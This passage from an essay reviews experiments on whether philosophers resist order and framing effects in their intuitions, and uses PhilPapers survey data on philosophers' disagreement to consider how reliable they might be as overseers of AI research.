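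Wording the choice in terms of deaths raised the share of philosophers who chose the risky programme from 32% to 79%. Their odds of choosing it rose from about 0.47 (32/68) to about 3.8 (79/21), a factor of about 8. The other academics' odds rose by a factor of about 6.4. A difference of this size between the groups could easily arise by chance (p = .41).

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would probably have detected a real one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report a 95% chance of detecting an interaction odds ratio of 0.81. Given how they coded their variables, this means they would almost certainly have noticed if the wording had multiplied the philosophers' odds by only about 2.8, for example if the philosophers had gone from 43% to 67% instead of to 83%. They could have missed a smaller benefit, but their confidence interval is narrower than this suggests. It runs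 from a multiplier for philosophers about three quarters as large as the other academics' to one about twice as large. So training in philosophy gives at most slight protection against this framing effect.

The evidence about order is less consistent. In the 2015 ratings of the trolley cases, philosophers showed a weak trend towards smaller order effects (p = .08), whereas in 2012 the overall trend ran slightly the other way. Expertise could still reduce order effects modestly, though neither study gives much reason to expect that.

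Professors who specialised in ethics were no less influenced by order than other philosophers, many of whom never work on ethics. The specialists rated the trolley pair alike 26% of the time when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The corresponding figures for the other philosophers were 42% and 52%. This does not establish that specialists are worse, because the interaction was not significant (p = .06) and was one of eleven such comparisons.

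When asked about the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 77% of the philosophers said they were familiar with the issues, 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. On framing effects, the figures were 62%, 26% and 13%. None of these groups showed smaller effects than other philosophers, and their order effects tended to be larger. But the groups were small (only about 65 philosophers claimed expertise on framing effects), so the study could have detected only a big difference. Self-declared experts are clearly not immune to these effects, but they could still have a small advantage.

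### The result about the doctrine did not replicate

In the 2015 study, the order of the cases no longer affected philosophers' views on the doctrine of double effect: 59% of those who read Switch first supported it, compared with 62% of those who read it second. In 2012, support was 16 points higher among those who read Switch first, a difference outside the 2015 study's confidence interval.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changes to the setup may have mattered. The disease and nuclear problems now came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, the moral luck cases were gone, and half of the participants had to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who didn't already know of such research took part under conditions close to the original ones. Of these, 22 of 40 endorsed the doctrine with Switch first and 14 of 26 with Push first. These rates are almost equal, but the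 sample is too small to rule out even a gap of 16 points.

Philosophers who had read Drop were, however, more likely than those who had read Push to endorse the principle that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better than harming someone less directly (32% against 22%). Non-philosophers showed no detectable effect. This fits the idea that philosophers adjust their principles to the verdicts they have just given, but it was one of several comparisons, and most of the others showed no effect for philosophers. So there is good evidence that order and wording change philosophers' verdicts on cases, but much weaker evidence that these changes affect their principles.

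### Does "200 people will be saved" mean exactly 200?

The psychologist David Mandel doubts that the disease problem reveals a mistake. The original problem has 600 people at risk. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), Mandel argues that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On this reading the two descriptions are not equivalent, because the first allows for more than 200 survivors and the second for more than 400 deaths. It then makes sense to choose the safe programme in the first version and gamble in the second.

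When Mandel gave people a similar problem about a war zone and asked how they had understood the numbers, 64% chose "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who chose "at least". It disappeared when the descriptions stated both how many people would be saved and how many would not.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that their second problem should then have shown the same pattern as the first, because it used the same kinds of wording. Instead, people who had just read a problem with the opposite wording gave answers much closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts on framing effects were no less affected, even though they presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact. The second problem gives their reply some support but doesn't settle the matter, because someone who reads the numbers as minimums may also want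 to stay consistent with the choice she has just made.

Larger experiments provide stronger evidence against Mandel's explanation. In one of his studies, with about 38 people per condition, adding the word "exactly" shrank the gap between the two versions from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs the experiment in class every year with "exactly" in the text. Across two years of classes, 63% of students chose to save 200 people for sure, but only 25% chose to let 400 die for sure.

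The objection is still partly right. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) compared 81 variants of such problems and attributes part of the usual effect to one-sided descriptions, which mention only survivors in one version and only deaths in the other. But a follow-up with 1,697 people, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026), still found framing effects among people who read complete descriptions. The programmes that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers read had the usual one-sided descriptions, so the gap of 47 points probably overstates how much the choice of words alone matters. The other academics read the same descriptions and showed a gap of similar size, so this doesn't show that philosophers are any better than other people. None of this applies to the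 trolley cases, which have no such numbers to misread.

### Can it be rational to respond to order?

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, separate "updating effects" from "genuine ordering effects". In an updating effect, a person's answer to a later case depends on what she read before it. In a genuine ordering effect, people have seen all the same material before they answer, and their answers still depend on the order in which they saw it. An updating effect alone is no reason to call a judgement unreliable, because the person may have learned something from the earlier case, just as a juror may reasonably think less of an alibi after hearing a second witness.

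On this classification, the shift in ratings of Switch is an updating effect. Someone who reads Push first might realise that diverting the boxcar in Switch also means killing a person who was in no danger, and so judge Switch more harshly. Someone who reads Switch first may realise this only after rating it.

This account is plausible for a newcomer, but much less so for a philosopher who has taught both cases for years, because she has had plenty of time to learn whatever she could about Switch from Push. In 2015 most of the philosophers said they already knew the trolley problem, and they showed order effects no smaller than the other philosophers did. Reading Push may still have reminded them of something, but a verdict that depends on which familiar consideration a person happens to have read about in the last minute is unstable in the way the critics had in mind.

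Horne and Livengood's distinction weakens one part of the case against philosophers. The 2012 result was a genuine ordering effect, which learning does not easily explain, because the question about the doctrine came after everyone had read both Switch and Push. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not replicate that result, and learning could in principle explain all the order effects that did replicate. Learning from an earlier problem cannot explain the effect of wording on the first disease problem, because those participants had not yet read another problem of that kind.

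Horne and Livengood also warn that anyone who rejects every judgement that is sensitive to order will have to reject nearly everything, because order affects perception, memory and responses to testimony. This is a good reply to the claim that philosophers should stop using intuitions altogether. But it defends everyone's intuitions equally, so it doesn't help an institution that wants to know whether philosophers' intuitions are better than other people's.

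### Are quick answers to a survey professional judgements?

Rini finds the 2012 results odd because philosophers have met the trolley cases many times, and the obvious response to a familiar question is to repeat one's usual answer. Someone who does this can't show an order effect, even if her original answer was badly biased. So before concluding that philosophers have poor intuitions, we should ask why some of them apparently came up with a new answer on the spot.

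Rini considers several explanations. Some participants may have lied about their qualifications or not paid attention. Some may never have formed a view and picked an answer because the survey required one. In a large survey of professional philosophers that offered a range of answers, only 47.9% simply said that one should or should not turn the trolley. The rest leaned one way, denied that there was a fact of the matter, or gave some other qualified answer. Other philosophers may have views that change from day to day. Rini thinks that even this is harmless as long as they know it and don't build theories on those views. She cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which the judgements lay people felt surest of were the least affected by order.

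The 2015 study answers much of this. People who spent a median of 98 seconds on a short case were affected just as much, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. The order effects also can't come only from philosophers who know their views are unsettled, because those who claimed stable opinions did no better. This weakens the hope that experts will recognise and discard their own shaky intuitions. However, it relies on a single question about stability, asked just after people had given their answers. Wright asked about confidence in particular judgements, which may be a better guide than a general claim to have a stable opinion.

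Rini's point about forced answers still applies to the disease problem. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so a philosopher might reasonably think them equally good. She would still have to pick one, and it would not be irrational to let the wording break the tie. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the trolley ratings, because participants could rate an action as neither good nor bad, or give two actions the same number if they thought them equally bad.

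Rini is also right that a philosopher's considered view is more than an answer given after a minute or two. Before publishing on the trolley problem, a philosopher would normally spend months on it and hear from colleagues who had read the cases in other orders. Schwitzgebel says in the discussion under his post that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the author's final view.

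But slow work can have order effects too. In the same discussion, the philosopher Mike Otsuka brings up a variant in which the sidetrack loops back, so that the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. Moral philosophers widely judge that one may turn the trolley here too. Otsuka suspects this is because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary case of turning a trolley. When he showed undergraduates a case like Push first and then a looping case, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, and these students had no training. If Otsuka is right, though, the order in which philosophers met the cases may have swayed the entire profession, and neither longer reflection nor discussion among colleagues would reveal it.

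Rini proposes testing whether philosophers' considered verdicts are stable by questioning the same philosophers at two different times, allowing "not sure" as an answer, and recording how confident they are. Until someone does this, the existing experiments are better evidence about verdicts given within a minute or two than about those a philosopher would defend in print. Overseers may have to give many quick verdicts. Someone who reviews forty arguments in a week can't spend months on each, and she will usually have just read another one. Whoever assigns the work could vary the order between reviewers so that it doesn't sway them all in the same way.

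Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still suspect that order stops mattering at some level of expertise, and they wouldn't expect Thomson to rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. They may well be right about her. But an institution could not have used anything on the 2015 questionnaire to find people like that, because verdicts were not clearly more stable among philosophers who had a doctorate, specialised in ethics, or claimed expertise or settled opinions.

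## Do other biases and other subjects show the same pattern?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effects of order and wording only on moral cases and choices between risks. Other things can also distort judgments, and philosophers might resist those better, or judge better in other branches of philosophy. Several researchers have tested this by comparing philosophers with lay people. In some of these experiments philosophers were about as biased as lay people, in one they seemed to be biased in the opposite direction, and in a few they did better.

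### Do outgoing people see free will differently?

Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Incompatibilists deny this. Among lay people, extraverts lean slightly towards compatibilism, although extraversion surely doesn't make anyone a better judge of the question. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) investigates whether this tendency disappears in people who know the free will debate well.

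They used a test to find such people, rather than relying on degrees or job titles. Their German participants first filled in a questionnaire about extraversion, read a description of a world in which everything is determined, and rated statements about free will on a seven-point scale. The participants then answered ten true-or-false questions about the debate, such as whether William James suggested that there could be a "soft determinism". They lost a point for each wrong answer, so someone who guessed at random would score zero on average.

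People with higher scores leaned more towards incompatibilism, and scores accounted for 9% of the variation in views. Warmth, one component of extraversion, accounted for about another 5%, close to the roughly 4% that extraversion accounts for among lay people. Schulz and colleagues found no sign that warmth predicted views less strongly among people who knew more.

An effect of this size is little help in predicting any one person's views. Five per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If warmth and views are both normally distributed, about 57% of the warmer half of participants would fall in the more compatibilist half, compared with 50% if warmth made no difference.

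It is also unclear how many participants were experts. The test covers what Goldman calls secondary questions, such as who said what. In a trial, 44 philosophy graduate students averaged 2.9 out of 10 on it. If few people in the main study scored near the top, the study could easily have missed a benefit that only specialists have.

Asking a philosopher twice may reveal that wording sways her, but it won't reveal the influence of her personality, because a warm philosopher will still be warm the second time. An institution can reduce that influence by using several overseers with different temperaments. But if it hires people who come across well in interviews, it may end up with a panel that leans towards compatibilism for no good reason.

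### Is it different if you are the one holding the gun?

Most moral theories imply that if Jim ought to do something, you ought to do it too in the same situation. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people judge accordingly. They used a well-known story in which an army captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the others if a foreign visitor shoots one of them. The visitor was "Jim" for some participants and "you" for others, and all of them said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

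In a second experiment, philosophers said whether it was permissible for "you" or for "John" to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had already asked undergraduates the same question. The table shows the percentage of each group who said yes.

| Question | Group | "You" | Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor obligated to shoot? | 62 philosophers | 36% | 9% |
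| | 40 undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Is it permissible to turn the trolley? | 49 philosophers | 89% | 64% |
| | Undergraduates (earlier study) | 65% | 90% |

Undergraduates were more willing to approve of the killing when someone else did it, while philosophers were more willing to approve when they would do it themselves. If this is right, philosophical training replaces one bias with another.

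One could reply that the difference is reasonable because philosophers may trust their own motives more than those of a stranger called Jim, and motives matter morally. Tobia and colleagues answer that this would justify the difference only if philosophers really had better motives, and they mention research suggesting that ethicists behave no more ethically than other philosophers and academics. They accept, however, that two experiments can't show that philosophers are as prone as lay people to framing effects in general.

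The bigger problem is that the samples were small. If the 62 philosophers were split about evenly, the gap between 36% and 9% is only about eight people. Horvath and Wiegmann looked for the same bias in a larger online study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), and found no significant effect in either group. They think there probably isn't one, and mention another failed replication. So the best-known evidence that philosophers have a bias of their own is now very weak.

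### Sharks, decoys and extra options

The switch from "you" to someone else was one of five framings in Horvath and Wiegmann's study. In another, Carl sees a shark swimming towards five people. If he makes loud noises, the shark will turn towards him and kill a fisherman on the way. Participants rated how much they agreed that Carl should make the noises. The result was described as "the five swimmers being saved" in one version and "the fisherman being killed" in the other. The other three framings were a version of the disease problem, a case of mental accounting (in which people treat equal costs differently depending on how they group them) and a case with a decoy (an extra option that makes a similar one look better).

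Across the five cases combined, the framing changed the verdicts of both moral philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When Horvath and Wiegmann looked at each case separately, they found a clearly significant effect for philosophers only in the disease problem, and for lay people in both the disease problem and the shark case. They see this as a real advantage for the philosophers.

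That conclusion is premature. If none of five framings has an effect, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. In a discussion with Schwitzgebel under their article, Wiegmann acknowledged that correcting for this would make the lay result in the shark case non-significant. He still expected the advantage to hold up, partly because another study had found that such wording influences lay people. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

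A reader of the article objected that the word "killed" may suggest that Carl wants the fisherman dead. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests this. He argued that if lay people read it into the story and philosophers don't, philosophers at least understand the case better. This would be a useful skill for an overseer, but it differs from having better intuitions about a case that everyone has understood.

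In an older argument, the philosopher Peter Unger described an effect similar to the decoy. He claimed that people who think it wrong to push a heavy man in front of a train would change their minds if the story also contained some irrelevant options. Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer tested this with lay people and moral philosophers in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020). The extra options made pushing look more acceptable overall, and Horvath and Wiegmann later listed this among the effects found in moral philosophers. This makes it harder to use philosophers' verdicts as evidence, because the author of a thought experiment decides which options to mention.

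### Knowledge and the textbook verdict

Most experiments on knowledge test whether experts give better verdicts overall, rather than whether they resist a particular bias. In two experiments from 2016, with 224 and 227 participants, Horvath and Wiegmann compared specialists in the theory of knowledge with lay people. When asked about a girl and a coin flip, 3.8% of the specialists agreed that she knew the outcome, compared with 33.8% of the lay people. The specialists look better here, since a belief about a coin flip is a standard example of a guess.

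Their other main finding is harder to interpret. In the fake barn case, Henry drives through a region full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. Textbooks report broad agreement that Henry doesn't know. Yet when Horvath and Wiegmann gave specialists new cases of the same form, the specialists tended to say that the person did know, as lay people did. So either the textbooks are wrong about what specialists think, or many specialists who accept the textbook verdict on Henry don't apply it to other cases of the same kind. A test for choosing overseers that used the textbook answer would have failed many of the specialists in the study.

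Philosophers can also differ sharply from everyone else. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery 2021) describes two studies by the psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman. In the first, 950 professors, 75 of them philosophers, and 224 lay people judged a Gettier case. In the second, 835 academics, 129 of them philosophers, and 112 lay people judged a case that raised a sceptical doubt. In both, the philosophers' verdicts differed dramatically from those of both lay people and other academics, so higher education can't explain the gap. Starmans and Friedman suggest that studying philosophy may create "a sort of echo chamber", but they don't claim to have established this.

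A study of students gives this suggestion some support. An article on the news site Daily Nous, *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, describes how Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel of the University of Warsaw followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years. They concluded that the philosophy students' verdicts came to differ because the students had learned the standard interpretations of particular cases. The results didn't fit the idea that training develops a general skill. If the standard interpretations are correct, the students have learned something, but knowing them won't help an overseer with a case that nobody has discussed yet.

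In *Philosophical Expertise Put to the Test*, Schindler and Saint-Germier (2022) offer a defence of philosophers that doesn't require them to be free of bias. They distinguish "immune" from "informed" experts, much as Horvath distinguishes immunity from mastery. Informed experts may give better verdicts even if irrelevant factors affect them as much as anyone. For example, if misleading wording lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% for lay people and from 90% to 80% for philosophers, philosophers would be just as biased but still far more accurate. Schindler and Saint-Germier compared philosophers and non-philosophers, 484 people in all, and report that the results support this version of the defence.

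Their distinction is sound, so studies of bias alone can't show that philosophers judge no better than lay people. But it is hard to show that the informed verdicts are better and not just more orthodox. Agreement with the profession can't show this if students learn the profession's verdicts case by case.

| Outcome | Study | Branch of philosophy | Factor or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
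| Philosophers biased too, with no clear advantage | Schwitzgebel and Cushman | Ethics, risky choice | Order and wording | Shifts about as large as other people's |
| | Schulz and colleagues | Free will | Warmth | About 5% of variation, similar to lay people |
| | *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* | Ethics | Extra options | Pushing looked more acceptable |
| | Horvath and Wiegmann | Ethics | Five framings together | Effect in both groups, no significant difference |
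| Philosophers biased in the opposite direction | Tobia and colleagues | Ethics | "You" or someone else | Gaps of 25 to 34 points, not replicated |
| Philosophers less biased | Horvath and Wiegmann | Ethics | "Saved" or "killed" (shark case) | Significant only for lay people, before correction |
| Different or better verdicts (not a test of bias) | Horvath and Wiegmann, 2016 | Knowledge | Does the girl know how the coin fell? | 3.8% of specialists and 33.8% of lay people agreed |
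| | Starmans and Friedman | Knowledge | Gettier case, sceptical doubt | Philosophers unlike lay people and other academics |
| | Schindler and Saint-Germier | Thought experiments | Informed expertise | Supports preferring philosophers' verdicts |

### How far can one generalise from these experiments?

Most of the rows about bias concern ethics, and many of the cases are variations on killing one person to save several. Tobia and colleagues warn against extending their results to other branches of philosophy, because different psychological processes may produce moral and non-moral intuitions. Other work points in the same direction as the ethics studies but concerns a different skill. *Philosophers' linguistic expertise* (2022), for instance, tested how people interpret words. There is too little evidence here to say whether philosophers are less biased than others on questions about belief,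 meaning or personal identity, which an overseer of AI research might well face.

The philosophers in these studies were also not a random sample. Tobia and colleagues surveyed people at a conference. In July 2026, The Experimental Philosophy Blog invited philosophers to join a new study by Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe on their intuitions about thought experiments. Philosophers who read that blog and accept the invitation probably know more than most about biases in intuition. This may make them more careful, or they may already have had little faith in intuitions, so it isn't obvious which way this distorts the results. Another problem, which Rini points out, is that philosophers who recognise a case are doing a different task from lay people seeing it for the first time.

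A shift in the average also doesn't show that any particular person is unreliable. Suppose changing the wording of a case lowers philosophers' average agreement by half a point on a seven-point scale. Every philosopher may have moved by half a point, which would hardly change anyone's mind. Or one in eight may have moved by four points, from clear agreement to clear disagreement, while the others didn't move at all. If everyone moved slightly, there is nobody to select, and an institution should simply average the answers of people who have read different versions. If only one in eight moved, it could gain a lot by finding the seven in eight who are steady.

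Most of the framing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because each participant saw only one version of each case. The retest that Rini proposes could find people whose judgments are steady if the second round used different versions and researchers then checked whether people who are steady on some cases are also steady on others. Even then, the retest would identify only people who have immunity, without showing whether they also have mastery.

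### Are intuitions as unstable as the critics think?

All of this assumes that lay people's intuitions vary a great deal with irrelevant things, which expertise could then protect against. Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, has come to doubt this. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants and argued that people of different cultures and ages have strikingly similar intuitions. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), he extended the argument to changes in the situation, including the kinds that the expertise defence is about. He admits that he would have predicted the opposite result for every experiment he reviews and has no idea how to explain the results.

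Stich and Machery accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that report differences by culture, gender, age, personality and other traits. Those studies had over 40 million participants in total, or about 93,000 without three enormous studies. They add that the failed replications Knobe mentions all concern findings from just two provocative papers, and that, as far as they know, nobody has tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that support his view.

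In his rejoinder, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that the differences exist but says that even the studies on Stich and Machery's list often show mostly agreement. Two groups can both clearly show a pattern but differ significantly in how strongly they show it. In research by Edouard Machery and colleagues, for example, people from four cultures all tended to deny that the person in a Gettier case has knowledge.

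Counting studies can't settle this, because neither side drew its studies at random and a large enough sample can make a tiny difference statistically significant. Settling it would require comparing effect sizes, which Stich and Machery leave out of their list because many of the original papers don't report them. They say that some effects are small and others considerably larger. The evidence both sides present seems to support Knobe's claim that many patterns recur across very different groups, but Stich and Machery seem right that this doesn't make differences rare.

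Stich and Machery's most relevant claim for the expertise defence is that philosophers' intuitions are often outliers. For example, many leading philosophers hold that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake, but a study of 3,530 people in 19 countries found that the stakes had virtually no effect on participants' judgments about knowledge. Stich and Machery acknowledge that few studies have tested whether philosophers differ from the participants in such studies. They infer the difference from what philosophers have published, and the fake barn experiments show that published agreement can be a poor guide to what specialists say about a new case.

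Even if intuitions are stable, they can be inaccurate, as Knobe recognises. He reanalysed a large cross-cultural survey on free will in which 47% of participants gave the compatibilist answer and 53% the incompatibilist one. If either answer is correct, at least 47% were wrong, even if the split is the same in every country. In another study he cites, people in seven countries agreed more readily that some laws are secret than that there could be secret laws. This widespread pattern is mistaken, because if some laws are secret, then there could be secret laws.

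Knobe's more recent work suggests why people might be divided in a stable way. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) argues that much of the conflict is within individuals, who feel drawn to both answers. He and Hannikainen tested this with fifteen thought experiments, asking people how conflicted they felt and tracking their mouse movements as they answered (The Experimental Philosophy Blog, April 2026). The more popular an answer was, the more the people who rejected it felt drawn to it.

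Some framing effects may arise because a person has two conflicting intuitions all along, and each wording strengthens one of them. An overseer's verdict would then leave out useful information. If she accepts an argument but feels a strong pull towards rejecting it, her verdict may well depend on how the author phrased it. An institution could ask overseers to record that pull along with their verdict, then reword the arguments that produced the strongest conflict and send them to a second person.

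## What does disagreement among philosophers show about their reliability?

Disagreement is a more direct sign of error than the unstable verdicts tested for in the experiments on order and wording. If two philosophers give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without knowing the right answer. So a group whose members often disagree can't be very accurate on average.

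The best data on how much philosophers disagree come from PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers report answers to 100 questions from 1,785 philosophers, 23% of the 7,685 they invited. In six English-speaking countries, they invited the regular staff of every philosophy department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members. Elsewhere, they invited philosophers who publish in English. Each respondent got 40 main questions and at least ten randomly chosen from the other 60. This is still the latest survey of its kind, since the project's list of publications, PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles*, contains only this one and a smaller one from 2009.

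Most questions offered a few short labels, such as "physicalism" and "non-physicalism". Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the published percentages count both. They could also endorse several answers, write in their own, or say that they were undecided, that the question was unclear or that there was no fact of the matter. The percentages leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue well enough. Someone who endorsed two answers counts towards both, so the percentages for one question can add up to more than 100%.

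### How accurate can a divided group be?

Suppose 100 philosophers split 60 to 40 between two answers, exactly one of which is true. Either 60 or 40 of them are right, so their average accuracy on this question is at most 60%, however clever or well trained they are. With three or more answers, their average accuracy is at most the share who chose the most popular one.

The table applies this to five questions from the survey. One of them, Newcomb's problem, involves a very reliable predictor and two boxes. The open box contains a thousand dollars. The closed box contains a million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Two-boxers argue that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always gets you a thousand dollars more. One-boxers point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million. The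 footbridge case is the same as Push. In normative ethics, roughly, consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by what a person of good character would do.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39%, one box 31%, other 30% | 56% |
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31%, other 18% | 38% |
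| Are there moral facts? | Realism 62%, anti-realism 26%, other 12% | 70% |
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32%, other 16% | 62% |
| Footbridge | Don't push 56%, push 22%, other 22% | 72% |

The last column counts only people who chose a listed answer (and, for normative ethics, only those who chose a single one). On Newcomb's problem, either 56% or 44% of the philosophers who take a side are right, so on average they do at best slightly better than chance. Across the five questions, the highest possible accuracy averages just under 60%, which philosophers would reach only if the most popular answer to every question were true.

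Some questions produced much more agreement. About 95% accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and only two people rejected it. 82% thought that abortion in the first three months is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 80% accepted that there is an external world we can know about, 77% would refuse to enter a machine that gives people pleasant illusory experiences, and 75% opposed capital punishment. When most philosophers agree, most of them could be right, but agreement on these questions is poor evidence of expertise. People rarely need philosophical training to believe in other minds and an external world, and views on abortion and capital punishment often go with a person's politics or religion.

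A philosopher can also reason well and still be wrong about a hard question. Someone who is 55% confident in two-boxing should expect to be wrong almost half the time on questions like this. In the survey, 70% of philosophers said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, the philosophers who are wrong may have reasoned well. But a company that relies on them to accept or reject an honesty test will still get a wrong answer.

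The ceiling applies only to the group's average reliability, so its best members can exceed it. In the 60–40 example, the 40 could be right about every philosophical question they consider. The survey would not identify them, because it records who disagrees with whom but not who is right.

The data give some indication of how large such a group could be. People who are right about everything agree with one another, so if there were many of them, you could predict much about a person's other answers from any one of them. Suppose that every question splits 60 to 40, that the same 40 people are always right, and that the other 60 answer each question independently. Then any one answer would account for at least about 20% of the variation in any other. In the 2020 survey, the most informative answers, about God and about physicalism, accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in the others on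 average. So it is very unlikely that 40% of philosophers are right about everything. But if only 5% were, the same calculation gives less than 1%, and they would go unnoticed in the data.

Chalmers's impression in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) is that the most able philosophers, by any reasonably neutral measure, disagree about the big questions roughly as much as philosophers in general do. He did not measure this. If he is right, the same low ceiling on reliability applies to them, and choosing philosophers by general ability would not produce a group that is mostly right about those questions.

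### Do specialists know better?

Specialists have spent the most time on the questions in their field, and in 2020 they often answered them differently from other philosophers. The table gives some examples, again leaving out "other" answers.

| Field | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | There is a god | 78% | 17% |
| Decision theory | Take one box | 23% | 46% |
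| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
| Theory of knowledge | What counts as "knowing" depends on context | 50% | 71% |
| Logic | Classical logic is correct | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy of mind | The mind is physical | 67% | 61% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man off the footbridge | 24% | 29% |

Specialising doesn't always bring philosophers closer to agreement. Logicians are more divided about classical logic than other philosophers are, and epistemologists are more divided about the role of context in knowledge claims. On these two questions, specialists can be more accurate than other philosophers only if most other philosophers are wrong.

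When a large majority of specialists favor one view, they may have learned something that others don't know. But people who already hold that view may also be more likely to enter the field, or specialists may adopt the views of their colleagues. An outsider should give the majority view extra weight only to the extent that specialists' knowledge explains why they hold it.

Self-selection is a natural explanation for the high share of theists in philosophy of religion. Most people have a view about God long before they study philosophy, and believers have an obvious reason to make a career of the subject. Suppose philosophy students start out with the same views as today's non-specialists, 17% of whom are theists. If studying the arguments changed nobody's mind, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as atheists to enter the field for it to end up 78% theist. If theists and atheists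 entered at the same rate, the arguments would have to convert almost three quarters of the atheists. A factor of 17 is large, but conversion on that scale seems harder to believe. Philosophers of religion are also more likely than others to oppose abortion and to think that the mind is not physical. This fits self-selection by religious believers, although someone persuaded by the arguments might also change her other views.

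This makes counting the specialists a bad way to find out whether they are right about God, though it doesn't show that they are wrong. Counting researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI could have the same problem, since people who already find those risks plausible are more likely to take up the subject.

Self-selection is a less plausible explanation of views on Newcomb's problem, because few people have a firm opinion about it before they study it. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an opinionated online commentary on the survey data, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes and 21% would take one. With so few respondents, chance alone could have moved the 73% figure by more than ten points, but the majority is clear. Decision theorists are practiced at separating what an action causes from what it is merely evidence of, and the argument for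 two-boxing depends on that distinction. So their knowledge may well have led them to the right answer.

The commentary instead calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong", because one-boxers end up richer. This is a familiar objection, and two-boxers usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Both sides agree about who gets the money but disagree about what makes a choice rational. We can't tell from the percentages whether training gave decision theorists insight into rationality or taught them all the same questionable standard.

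Philosophers sometimes seem to take on the views of the place where they trained. In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) recalls G. A. Cohen's observation about the analytic–synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") from those whose truth also depends on the world. Most of Cohen's peers at Oxford accepted the distinction, while most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard did not. Both groups were well informed, but at least one had learned a mistake.

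The surveys suggest that conformity doesn't fully explain philosophers' views. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers describe a companion to the 2009 survey in which philosophers guessed how their colleagues had answered. On average, philosophers from the leading departments guessed that 68% of those who took a side considered aesthetic value subjective, but only 45% did. So philosophers can't have become objectivists about aesthetic value to join what they took to be the majority. They also expected an even split on the analytic–synthetic distinction, but 71% accepted it. They were wrong about the most popular view on four of the thirty questions, and their average estimates were within about one percentage point on only five.

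They may still have copied their teachers or the other specialists in their field. But the country where they trained seems to make little difference. In 2020, the correlation between having a British or American PhD and giving any particular answer was at most about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation. Differences between individual departments could be larger, as in Cohen's example.

The wrong guesses also matter because received wisdom probably depends less on what most philosophers believe than on what most of them think the majority believes, as Bourget and Chalmers (2014) point out in *What do philosophers believe?* A philosopher may leave a good argument out of a paper because she wrongly assumes that nearly everyone rejects one of its premises. An overseer who asks a philosopher what the profession thinks may get a poor answer even from someone who knows the arguments well.

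To find out why specialists differ, researchers would have to ask students for their views before they choose a field and again years later. If the students' views changed, researchers would also have to check whether they changed in the same direction under teachers with different views. The Warsaw study followed undergraduates over several years, but it tracked only their verdicts on thought experiments.

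### Did philosophers change their minds between 2009 and 2020?

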